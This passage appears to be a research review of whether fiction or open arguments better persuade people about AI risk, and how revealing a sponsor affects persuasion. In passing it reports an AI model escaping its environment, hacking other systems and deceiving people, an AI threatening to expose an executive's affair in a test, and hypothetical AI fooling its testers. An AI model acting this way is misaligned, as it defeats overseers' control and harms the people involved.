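| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The last column is only a guide, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies and some of Braddock and Dillard's comparison groups may have read arguments. But it shows that stories can have a clear effect compared with nothing and still have only a small advantage over arguments. For beliefs, arguments seem to work nearly as well as stories. The 95% confidence interval for the story's advantage runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so either could be slightly better.

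### Beliefs, intentions and actions

Differences in comparison group don't explain every disagreement. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* compared stories with statistics in health messages and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Oschatz and Marker agree about intentions and also found no advantage for stories on beliefs, but they found that stories had more influence on attitudes.

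The difference may come from the kind of message. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* examines evidence that campaigns use to support a claim, such as one patient's experience or the percentage of patients who recover. Oschatz and Marker compared complete stories, which have a plot and characters, to material such as brochures and lessons. A two-sentence account of a patient's experience in a leaflet is unlikely to absorb a reader.

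A meta-analysis by Allen and Preiss (1997) found that statistics were more persuasive than stories overall, by r = 0.10. Shen and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they included many newer studies, because video storytelling has improved, or because they looked only at health, but they didn't test these explanations.

If this pattern holds for AI, a story's advantage over an essay would be smallest for beliefs, such as whether an AI system could escape human control, and larger for whether people intend to do something about it. But the pattern isn't universal. *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* (Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, 2010) describes a study of a breast cancer storyline in a Spanish-language soap opera. Viewers learned a good deal about the disease, but only the men became more likely to say they would have a mammogram or encourage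 someone else to have one.

People also don't always act on their intentions. Only four of Oschatz and Marker's studies measured what people did later, and in those, stories had a larger effect by 0.15 standard deviations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on a range of issues. The chatbots changed people's attitudes and got them to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but the researchers found no sign that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. A conversation with a chatbot isn't a story, but this result is a good reason not to assume that the message that changes more minds will also lead more people to act.

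### Print, film and fiction

Shen and colleagues report that stories on audio or video had a significant advantage over factual messages (r = 0.086). Printed stories had a smaller advantage (r = 0.048), which only just missed significance (p = 0.058). The difference between print and the other media could easily be chance (p = 0.33), so these results don't show that films persuade better than books. Braddock and Dillard also found no difference between media.

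The printed stories were also short, ranging from 73 to 1,212 words with a median of 400. Stories of 400 words or more had an average advantage of r = 0.071, compared with 0.007 for shorter ones. So the weak result for print may just mean that a story needs more than a few paragraphs to persuade. A typical novel is about 200 times as long as the median story, and nobody knows whether the benefit of length continues that far. Length made no clear difference for audio and video, which lasted between 72 seconds and 11 minutes.

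The effect also seems to depend on what people are being asked to do. Stories persuaded better than facts when the aim was to prevent a disease or detect it early, but not when it was to get people to stop smoking or drinking (r = −0.008). Shen and colleagues suggest that addictions are hard to change with any message. Supporting a law on AI takes much less effort than quitting smoking, so the prevention and detection results are probably more relevant to AI.

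Many of the stories in this research are true, or written to sound like a real patient's account. For invented stories alone, Oschatz and Marker found an advantage over factual messages of only 0.07 standard deviations at first and 0.08 at follow-up, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. True stories did slightly better, at 0.09 and 0.11. Oschatz and Marker treat the difference at follow-up as meaningful, but only four studies used true stories, and 0.11 is hardly different from 0.08. These results don't show that fiction persuades less than true stories or, more importantly for novels and films about AI, that it persuades more than an argument.

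### Do arguments last longer?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a story's effect should fade faster than an argument's, because people think harder about an argument. Appel and Richter's sleeper effect implies instead that a story should become more persuasive relative to an argument over time.

Oschatz and Marker found that stories' advantage over open arguments barely changed over time. It was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 at follow-ups, which took place between one day and six months later, about two months on average. This doesn't show that the stories' effects lasted, because none of these comparisons included people who had read nothing. If a story's effect fell from 0.40 to 0.25 while an argument's fell from 0.26 to 0.11, the story would still be ahead by 0.14.

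The meta-analysis also tested whether stories persuade better because they absorb people (transportation). Stories absorbed people more than factual messages did, and people who were more absorbed were slightly more persuaded. But multiplying these two links gives an effect of only 0.01, while the remaining advantage of stories was 0.13. Absorption therefore explained very little of the difference, although few studies had measured it and the analysis could have missed a larger role. At follow-up, the effect through absorption was no longer statistically significant.

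### A drama and a factual programme about pregnancy

Moyer-Gusé and Nabi examined other possible reasons for a story's advantage. They showed 367 students either a television drama or a factual programme about the difficulties of an unplanned teenage pregnancy. The students answered questions straight afterwards and again two weeks later. The study was the first to test several predictions of Moyer-Gusé's own theory, the entertainment overcoming resistance model.

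The researchers found that the drama produced less reactance because viewers thought it was less intended to persuade them and felt a bond with the characters, much as they might with a friend. People resent advice less from a friend than from an authority. In the AI thriller, a warning could sound less like a lecture if it came from an engineer viewers had grown fond of.

Identification, which means imagining oneself as a character and sharing their goals and feelings, had a separate effect. Students who identified with a character thought of fewer objections. They also felt more at risk of an unplanned pregnancy themselves, but this appeared only in the second survey, two weeks later, and not in the one taken on the day.

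Students who were more absorbed in the drama, or "transported" by it, came up with more objections, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. It also conflicts with Green and Brock's finding that absorbed readers of "Murder at the Mall" circled fewer passages as false. Perhaps paying close attention to a plot makes its weak points easier to notice. It's also possible that students already had strong views about teenage pregnancy and were readier to argue about it than about stabbings in shopping malls.

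The researchers controlled which programme people watched, but not how much they liked the characters or how absorbed they became, so these links could have other causes. In earlier work by Cohen and Tal-Or, telling viewers in advance what would happen changed how absorbed they were without affecting identification, while telling them good or bad things about a character changed identification without affecting absorption. An experiment on AI drama could use both methods to find out whether absorption or identification weakens objections.

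Two programmes also differ in more than whether they tell a story, since the drama may have had better actors or a larger budget.

### How far do open arguments about AI move people?

A story about AI risk only needs to persuade better than the open arguments people would otherwise meet, and some of those are not very persuasive. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants gave the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read a short argument, and then gave the probability again. The table compares the main poll, which had 500 participants, with three other tests.

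| Study | Message | Compared with | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Own earlier answer | Probability of catastrophe up by about 1.3% |
| *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* | Five headlines with opening lines | People who saw no headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe up by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
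| Hou and colleagues | Seven to eight pages of warnings | Own earlier answer | AI's effect on society rated 0.40 points worse on a five-point scale |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion lasting about an hour | Own earlier answer | Probability of catastrophe up by 6 percentage points |

In the main AI Impacts poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If the arguments had no effect and people were as likely to raise their estimate as lower it, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. So it isn't certain that the arguments had any effect.

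Asking people how convincing they found a message is a poor substitute for measuring what they believe before and after it. One of the eleven arguments tested was a fake that claimed to explain why AI might threaten humanity, but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, yet it raised estimates less than most of the others. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

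Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as technology developing too fast or producing catastrophic tools, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent, which is closer to the plot of most films, came next. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post pointed out that the appeal gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, when the average participant had started at 24%, so the number may have pulled people's estimates down towards it. With only about 45 people for each argument, the ranking could change in a second poll.

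In a small early round, AI Impacts showed each argument with counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. Films seldom give reasons why their plot couldn't happen, so stories may have an advantage over arguments that present both sides, though a one-sided essay has the same advantage.

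Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report the largest of these tests, with 10,800 people across three experiments, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, and some participants saw five of these items about existential risk. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points (a guess, for illustration), the effect of these headlines would be about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the implied effect of an argument on attitudes in health research.

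The question was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe or be *capable* of causing one, and a person can think AI is capable of something that will probably never happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how much it would matter. People thought existential risks were less likely than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Reading about extinction didn't consistently make them care less about those harms, though in one experiment people who had read about it rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after correcting for the number of tests, and the next experiment didn't replicate it.

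Hou and colleagues gave 97 people far more to read, with warnings taken from a report on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an account of experiments in which AI models behaved like disloyal employees. Afterwards, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society, and their faith in safety testing had fallen by 0.32 points.

Their answers about humans losing control of AI apparently didn't move towards the warnings. Average agreement fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07. But the questions after the reading were harder to agree with. Before it, for example, people said whether humans might come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Among people who read neutral explanations of chatbots and other language models, agreement fell by 0.29 or 0.41 points, depending on the wording of the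 text. For neutral explanations of recommendation systems it fell by 0.69 or 0.75. Using those groups for comparison, the effect of the warnings was somewhere between

−0.14 − (−0.29) = 0.15 and −0.14 − (−0.75) = 0.61 points.

This comparison suggests that the warnings made readers more worried about losing control. But Hou and colleagues didn't make the comparison themselves, and the neutral texts could have reassured people.

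At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the event's effect. People chose between wide ranges, and the middle person moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 attendees, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

Estimates rose at this event even though it also included counterarguments. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be safer than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Soares could reply to such objections, which isn't possible with a list on a screen. The setting may also have mattered. Attendees had just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone, and they may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

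Longer messages may persuade more, but the table alone doesn't establish this, because the longest message also had the most willing audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. None of these studies checked whether the changes lasted.

### Jobs and children before extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to find messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

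This method ranks messages well but can't measure how much any of them persuades. One of the six themes has to come last even if they all work well or none does. The study didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning theme, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

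The ranking is still consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. It doesn't show that messages about extinction are useless, although Trippenbach and colleagues come close to saying so. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction changed how people saw that risk, and people can learn something new from a message even if it appeals to them less than one about jobs.

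One of the 18 messages took what the researchers call a storytelling approach. In a single sentence, someone describes an AI therapist that seemed good until it made them doubt what was real. The message performed so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. This result is weak evidence about stories in general, since one sentence has no room for a plot or a character the reader could get to know.

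### Has anyone compared an AI story with an AI argument?

There seems to be no experiment comparing AI fiction with an argument of equal length that makes the same points. Ward's team compared stories about individual victims with statistical accounts of the same AI harms and found only a small difference in concern. Mara and colleagues compared a science fiction story with a leaflet, but both were about a friendly robot.

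The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from political message testing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

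For the second round, in August 2026, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of a recent event, now known as the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

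This suggests that a story can work where an appeal to authority fails. Appeals to authority also did worst in the AI Impacts poll. But the second script had other changes, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people stupid, and the findings include no numbers. More importantly, the incident was real, so it gave people evidence that an AI system could escape, which an invented incident would not. To separate the effect of the story from the effect of the evidence, Engagious would have needed a third script with an equally gripping fictional escape and a fourth that reported the real one as a dry list of facts.

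In the second round, people also mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Engagious thinks these gave them a familiar reference point. If so, fiction may sometimes help an open argument made years later, and a comparison of one story with one essay would miss this effect.

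Stories and arguments are also hard to separate in practice. Hou and colleagues' warnings were open arguments, but they included an episode from an artificial test in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, threatens to reveal an executive's affair. Like a story, the episode has characters, a secret and a threat. Some of an argument's apparent effect could come from a story inside it.

### Effect per reader and number of readers

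All of these experiments measure how much a message changes the people who read it. Its effect on public opinion also depends on how many people that is:

people persuaded = number of readers × share of readers persuaded.

In an invented example, 300,000 people read an essay about AI risk, and it convinces 8% of them that AI could escape human control. Ten million people watch a film on the same theme, and it convinces 2%:

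- essay: 300,000 × 0.08 = 24,000 people
- film: 10,000,000 × 0.02 = 200,000 people

The essay is four times as persuasive per person, but the film persuades about eight times as many people. Even so, in a country with 260 million adults, the film would raise the share who hold this belief by less than 0.1 percentage points, a change too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

The number of people who choose to watch a story or read an argument could matter much more than which one persuades better in a laboratory. By the rough calculation from the health research, a story has less than twice the effect of an argument on attitudes, and about the same effect on beliefs. But a hit film can have hundreds of times as many viewers as a serious essay has readers.

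But not every story gets a large audience. Most novels sell few copies, and a headline on a popular news site may reach more people than most films. A fair comparison would be between a typical story and a typical essay, or the most successful of each. Open arguments have had plenty of publicity too. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low anyway. Many people presumably saw the news and didn't think about it for long.

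An open argument about AI risk also seems to attract people who already find it plausible. Before the Harvard event, half the attendees put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% or higher, while the median in the AI Impacts polls was 11%. The two surveys worded the question differently, and Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, which probably explains part of the gap.

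Estimates rose most among attendees who had heard little about the subject, by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. But only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the subject before. People go to see a thriller for other reasons, such as the cast, so its audience should include many more newcomers. That could make up for a weaker effect on each of them.

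## What changes when the audience learns of the intent or the sponsor?

When people learn that somebody used a story to persuade them, they usually think less of whoever was behind it, but they may go on believing what they learned from it. Most of the evidence comes from advertising, where researchers have tested notices such as "sponsored content" for years. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with a story about AI.

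### How people deal with persuaders

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) pointed out that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuasion. They proposed that people build up this "persuasion knowledge" over the years and draw on it when they recognise an attempt to influence them.

Suppose the end credits of the AI thriller thank a company that sells safety tests for AI systems. This can change a viewer's reaction only if they notice the name and realise that the film may be an attempt to influence them. They then have to work out a motive, perhaps that the company wants a law forcing AI developers to buy its tests. Finally, they have to resist, for example by thinking of objections to the film or deciding not to trust the company.

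The process can stop at any of these steps, and a viewer who works out the motive may not mind it. In the model, people use a persuasion attempt to revise their view of the persuader as well as the product, so someone who decides that the company is sincerely worried about AI might come to respect it. But recognising a tactic can also change what it means to the audience. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) uses this idea to explain why readers turn against a news site when they realise that one of its articles is an advertisement. Similarly, a frightening scene in which the AI system fools its testers might start to look like a sales pitch.

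Viewers could learn about the thriller's purpose or status in four ways, which are easy to confuse:

| Information | When it comes | What viewers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction label | Usually before the film | The events didn't happen |
| Warning | Before the film | Somebody may try to change their mind |
| Disclosure | With the film | A sponsor paid for it, and perhaps why |
| Exposure | After the film, usually from a third party | A sponsor paid for it and kept quiet |

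A fiction label doesn't suggest a motive, which may be why Green and Brock's labels made no consistent difference. Learning about a hidden sponsor gives viewers two new reasons for distrust, the sponsor's motive and the secrecy.

Studies also measure different kinds of damage. A viewer might stop believing the film's message, think less of its author or sponsor, or distrust the next film about AI risk. An experiment that finds one of these effects may provide no evidence about the others.

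### Fact, fiction or fake

Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, tested a harsher label than "fiction". They gave 186 British adults either "Murder at the Mall", the story about a stabbing that Green and Brock had used, or an unrelated story by the same author. They told some readers of the murder story beforehand that it was non-fiction, some that it was fiction, and others that it was a fake, meaning that the author had passed off invented events as true. Everyone then used a seven-point scale to answer questions about how dangerous psychiatric patients are.

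| What participants read | Average belief in danger | Difference from unrelated story (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Murder story as fiction | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Murder story as non-fiction | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Murder story as fake | 4.46 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated story | 3.90 | – |

Readers who thought the story was a fake still ended up 0.56 points higher than the comparison group, about half the difference for readers who thought it was fiction. Thinking the story was a fake therefore weakened its effect on readers' beliefs but did not eliminate it. With about 40 people in each group, the gap between the fiction and fake groups could plausibly be from almost nothing to 0.9 standard deviations. The gap between the non-fiction and fake groups was significant only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

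The fake label also made readers less absorbed in the story, which could explain part of its effect. Appel and Malečkar separately surveyed 135 students, who expected to be less absorbed in a fake story than in fiction or news. The students rated news 4.2 out of 5 for trustworthiness, fiction 2.7 and fakes 1.7. So people know that fiction is less reliable than news, but the readers of "Murder at the Mall" didn't seem to apply this knowledge.

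*Amazing but true* suggests that people rely more on factual stories than on fictional ones when they revise their picture of the world. The label "fake" would suit a documentary about AI that turned out to contain staged scenes, but it doesn't obviously apply to a thriller, because nobody claims that a thriller's events are true.

### Warnings before the story

Moyer-Gusé's theory implies that a story should be less persuasive if people know in advance that it is meant to persuade. *Narratives' Impacts on Attitudes* (Frazer, Robinson and Knobloch-Westerwick, 2021) tested this with 171 American students. Each student read four 600-word stories, on immigration, abortion, healthcare and the death penalty. Each story favoured one side without stating a position. Some students read the stories as fiction from a book called *Imagined World*. For others, the book was called *The Advocate: Short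 Fiction with a Stance*, with "stance" in large red capitals. Two more groups read the same material as news, one with a red "opinion editorial" label and one without.

Students' attitudes moved towards the views in the stories by an average of 6.2 points on a scale from −50 to 50. The students who answered again two days later had moved 5.6 points at first and were still 3.6 points from where they started. The signals of persuasive intent made no significant difference to these changes or to how much students mentally argued with the stories. Presenting the stories as fiction rather than news made no difference either.

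Frazer and colleagues conclude that any effect of the signals is too small to matter in practice, but their evidence can't support this. With about 85 students per group, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect of a signal that halved the attitude change. The signals were also weak. When students later rated sample pages for apparent intent to persuade, pages with a signal scored 5.65 out of 7 and pages without one scored 5.32, so students seem to have suspected persuasive intent in all the formats.

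A longer warning worked better in an experiment about advertising. Researchers in Austria showed 156 students a newspaper web page with an article praising a sportswear brand they had invented. Some students saw a "Paid advertisement" badge above the headline. Some first saw a pop-up warning that certain articles on the site came from sources that weren't independent and might steer readers' thinking. Others saw both, or neither.

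The badge alone had no detectable effect on students' distrust of the article, and about 82% of the students who saw it did not recognise it. The pop-up made students more distrustful, and the badge had more effect on those who had seen the pop-up. More distrustful students also felt more reactance, which the researchers measured with statements about disliking being told how to feel about the brand. In Friestad and Wright's model, the badge failed at the first step because most students did not recognise it, and students could learn what to look for from the pop-up.

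This experiment measured distrust of an article and annoyance at its author's tactics, so we can't tell whether the warning protected anyone's beliefs. A thriller is also not much like a newspaper advertisement. A cinema could show a similar warning before the film, but viewers might get absorbed in the plot and forget it over the next two hours.

### Notices with the film

*Disclosing Brand Placements in Movies* is closer to the AI thriller because it describes an experiment with a film clip. A brand placement is a product that a company pays to have in a film. The experiment compared three groups, with 191 people in total. One group saw no notice, one saw a notice naming the commercial source, and one saw a notice giving both the source and the intent to persuade.

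Viewers who were notified of both the source and the intent of the placement thought less of it, which in turn lowered their opinion of the brand. Viewers who were highly involved in the clip reacted this way even if the notice didn't state the intent, but less involved viewers reacted only if the notice stated it.

This result is a problem for the idea that absorbed viewers are too busy to resist. Perhaps people who are enjoying a film resent an advertiser for intruding on it. They may also pay more attention to everything on the screen, including the notice. For the AI thriller, a sponsor's name in the opening credits might be enough to put off the keenest viewers, while others would need a sentence explaining what the sponsor wants. But the damage here was to a brand, whose product usually has nothing to do with the film's plot. The thriller's plot is about the danger of AI, and viewers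 can dislike the sponsor and still find that danger believable.

A notice should matter most when people don't already know what it discloses. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, a "Sponsored" label on a Facebook post affected people's use of persuasion knowledge when a celebrity had posted it but not when the brand had, presumably because people already knew that a brand's own posts are advertising. Likewise, visitors to the Future of Life Institute's website would learn very little from a notice on *Slaughterbots*, but the same notice on a Hollywood thriller could surprise people.

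Boerman and Van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and found that awareness of disclosures was rather low. The effects varied with the wording, timing and duration of the disclosure, and the findings on brand attitudes were inconclusive. A larger, later review by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content*, pooled 57 data sets from 61 papers. It found that, on average, disclosure makes attitudes to the brand less favourable and reduces the perceived credibility of the content.

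*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), another meta-analysis, found that people usually rate a company's actions less favourably when they use persuasion knowledge, but that results differ considerably between studies. *When Consumers Smell a Sell in Personal Stories* (2025) examines how stories about social media influencers' own lives can backfire when companies pay the influencers to tell them. Followers may feel they know an influencer, much as viewers feel they know a character, so a hidden payment could seem like a betrayal by a friend.

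### Can disclosure make people more trusting?

A clearer disclosure can also leave a sponsor with a better reputation than a vaguer one does. Krouwer, Poels and Paulussen (2019), in *Moving towards transparency for native advertisements on news websites*, showed 453 people an advertisement about drinking water during exercise, written like a news article. It carried one of four notices. The vaguest was "partner content", and another was "Sponsored by Spa Water". The other two added an explanation, either that the site's journalists had not been involved or that advertising paid for the site's journalism.

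| Notice | Recognised advertising on the page | Credibility of advertisers who use this notice (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 60% | 3.79 |
| "Sponsored by Spa Water" | 77% | 3.79 |
| Sponsor, plus who wrote it | 81% | 3.91 |
| Sponsor, plus how advertising funds news | 86% | 4.14 |

Krouwer and colleagues attribute the higher credibility to transparency, since people who saw the longer notices thought the sponsorship was more open. That may be right, but the most successful notice also gave readers a reason to approve of advertising, by telling them that sponsors were paying for their news. A notice that reads "this film helps to pay for research into safe AI" might do well for the same reason.

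The experiment also had no group without a notice. Before asking about credibility, the researchers told everyone that the article was an advertisement and showed them its notice again. The results therefore compare good and bad ways of disclosing sponsorship to people who already know about it. They don't contradict the meta-analysis, and they can't show that disclosure works better than successful concealment. They suggest that a backer who plans to disclose should do so clearly, because readers may blame the backer for a vague phrase such as "partner content" without giving any credit for honesty.

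### Who gets the blame?

Amazeen and Wojdynski measured damage to the publisher and to wider institutions. They showed a representative sample of 800 Americans an article about mobile banking on a page from *Vox*, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. For most participants, the article was labelled as sponsored, and some of the labels named Bank of America. For the rest, it was presented as ordinary news next to a normal advertisement.

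Only 9% of those who saw a labelled article recognised it as advertising. The rate was 3% when the label said "partner content" and 12% with the most explicit wording, "paid advertisement from" followed by the bank's name. These rates are far below those in the table above, probably because Krouwer and colleagues counted people who said there was advertising on the page, while Amazeen and Wojdynski counted only those who pointed to the article itself.

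People who recognised the article as advertising rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. Since so few people noticed, the average loss across all readers was tiny:

0.09 × (4.46 − 3.93) ≈ 0.05 points.

A sponsor could conclude from this that an inconspicuous notice satisfies the rules and has almost no downside. But almost nobody learns of the sponsor from such a notice, so if a journalist later reports the sponsorship, many viewers may feel that the sponsor hid it, even though its name was in the credits.

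On a scale from 0 to 100, people who recognised the advertisement felt colder towards advertising in general than those who did not (34 compared with 46), but warmer towards journalism (60 compared with 51). Spotting the imitation may have made them appreciate real journalism more. But researchers cannot randomly assign people to notice a label. Those who noticed it were younger and better educated, and may already have liked journalism more.

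Political sponsors are more relevant to AI than banks, and their effect on trust in news was worse. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite an experiment by Iversen and Knudsen in which people trusted political news less after seeing a sponsored article on a political theme. This kind of harm would worry people who campaign on AI risk, because viewers who feel tricked by one film may also distrust an honest report about AI from someone unconnected with it.

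Distrust could also shrink the audience. *The Deceptiveness of sponsored news articles* describes an experiment with 343 people. Those who recognised a sponsored article as advertising thought it was lower in quality, liked the sponsor less and were less willing to share the article. Feeling deceived explained much of this. Films depend heavily on people recommending them, so a film could lose viewers if people discovered its hidden sponsor, even if everyone who saw it remained just as convinced.

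Charities and campaign groups might face less suspicion than companies because they have nothing to sell, or harsher criticism because people expect better of them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) notes that research on persuasion knowledge has mostly examined traditional advertising, so there is little evidence either way.

### Finding out afterwards

*Persistence of belief change in the face of deception* (Green and Donahue, 2011) reports the experiment closest to a late exposure, where the audience learns of the intent or sponsor after reading. Of the 160 participants, some read a story about drug addiction among children, presented as either fiction or fact, and a comparison group read no story. Some of those who read it as fact then learned that it was inaccurate because of an honest mistake, while others learned that the author had deliberately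 deceived them.

The story changed beliefs in every group that read it, including the group that found out about the deception. Those readers had a much lower opinion of the author but the same opinion of the characters, and they didn't change their beliefs back. When Green and Donahue asked people to circle parts of the story that seemed false, those readers' answers suggested that they wanted to correct for the inaccuracies but couldn't do it effectively.

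With only about 30 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. This one could therefore have missed a partial reduction in the story's effect after the revelation. Appel and Malečkar's fake label seemed to weaken the belief, but their readers saw it before the story and could read more sceptically, whereas Green and Donahue's readers had already taken the story in. Green and Donahue's story also had no detectable effect on wider opinions about drug policy, so their experiment can't show how the revelation affects those opinions.

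False information often continues to affect people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, which Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) describe in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* One likely reason is that people prefer a complete account of an event to an accurate one with a gap in it, according to the psychologist Rhi Willmot, who draws on research by Hamby and colleagues. If a correction removes the cause of an event without offering another, people tend to keep the old one. Corrections work better when they supply a different cause.

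If a journalist reveals that a testing company paid for an AI thriller, viewers still have the film's vivid account of how an AI system could fool its testers. To change their belief that this could happen, the journalist would also have to explain how real safety tests work and why the trick in the film would fail, assuming it would.

Discovering a story's hidden sponsor also differs from discovering that the story was false. Green and Donahue's readers learned that the story was false, which gave them good reason to reconsider what they had learned from it. The thriller's viewers always knew that it was fiction, and would learn only that somebody had a motive for telling it. They would have less reason to change their beliefs about AI, though perhaps just as much reason to resent the sponsor. No experiment seems to have tested this by revealing a story's hidden sponsor weeks or months later.

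### The sleeper effect

Even if learning of the intent or sponsor weakens a belief at first, the belief may recover. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues measured the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The film's effect was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's team suspected that the soldiers had forgotten the film's source sooner than its message. Appel and Richter later proposed a similar explanation for readers of fiction.

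Later experiments complicated this explanation, because people whose opinions had shifted could often still name the untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland and Walter Weiss therefore proposed that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the message. Someone might remember that a testing company paid for the thriller, yet not think of it when discussing whether AI systems can deceive people.

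An invented example shows what counts as a sleeper effect. Suppose people who haven't seen the film rate the danger of AI deception at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, both at first and six weeks later. Viewers who trust the film's source rate the danger at 4.8 at first and 4.5 after six weeks. Viewers who learn just after the film that its source is untrustworthy rate it at 4.1 at first.

- If they rise to 4.4, this is an *absolute* sleeper effect, because the film's influence has grown.
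- If they stay at 4.1, it is a *relative* sleeper effect, because they have lost less ground than the viewers who trusted the source.
- If they had reacted so badly that they started at 3.7 and then returned to 4.0, it would be neither. A backlash would have worn off, leaving the film with no influence.

Researchers argued for decades over whether the sleeper effect exists, and reviewers in 1973 thought it so unreliable that psychologists should give up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found that it does occur if the message is persuasive on its own and the reason for distrust is strong enough to make the message less persuasive at first. The effect was larger among people who were able and motivated to think about the message, and when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message.

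The effect of a warning depends partly on whether it comes before or after the message. In 17 experiments, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues told people either before or after a message that they shouldn't trust it, and found the sleeper effect mostly when the warning came afterwards. They proposed that the warning acts like a second, opposing message, and that the more recent of the two fades faster.

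This predicts that the timing of a revelation will matter a great deal. If a newspaper names the thriller's sponsor a week before the premiere, viewers will watch with the sponsor in mind and their distrust should last. If it names the sponsor the morning after, viewers may be put off for a few weeks and then gradually return to the film's view of AI. Research on factual misinformation has similarly found that belief falls sharply after a correction and then gradually rises again.

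The effect of an exposure two years later is harder to predict. In the sleeper experiments, people generally learned about the source in the same session as the message. After two years, viewers may have forgotten much of the film, so less of its message would remain to influence them once the distrust faded. Unlike a single sentence about a source, a scandal may also stay in the news for months. If journalists mention the film each time, they would keep renewing the connection between the film and its source, which viewers need to lose for a sleeper effect to occur.

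The theory is also about belief in the message, and it doesn't imply that the sponsor's reputation will recover. People could come to believe the film again and still refuse to listen to the company that paid for it.

### When would hiding the sponsor pay?

A backer who wants to change opinion has to weigh the extra influence of a concealed story against the chance of exposure. The following illustration uses invented numbers, in standard deviations. Suppose a story shifts opinion by *g* if nobody learns who paid for it and by *l* if the sponsor is open about it. If the story comes out as a concealed campaign, opinion ends up *h* below where it started. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the average effect of concealment is

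(1 − p) × g − p × h.

Concealment does better than disclosure only if this is greater than *l*, which means that

p < (g − l) / (g + h).

With g = 0.30, l = 0.20 and h = 0.20, the break-even chance of exposure is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, so the backer would do better to disclose if the chance is higher than that.

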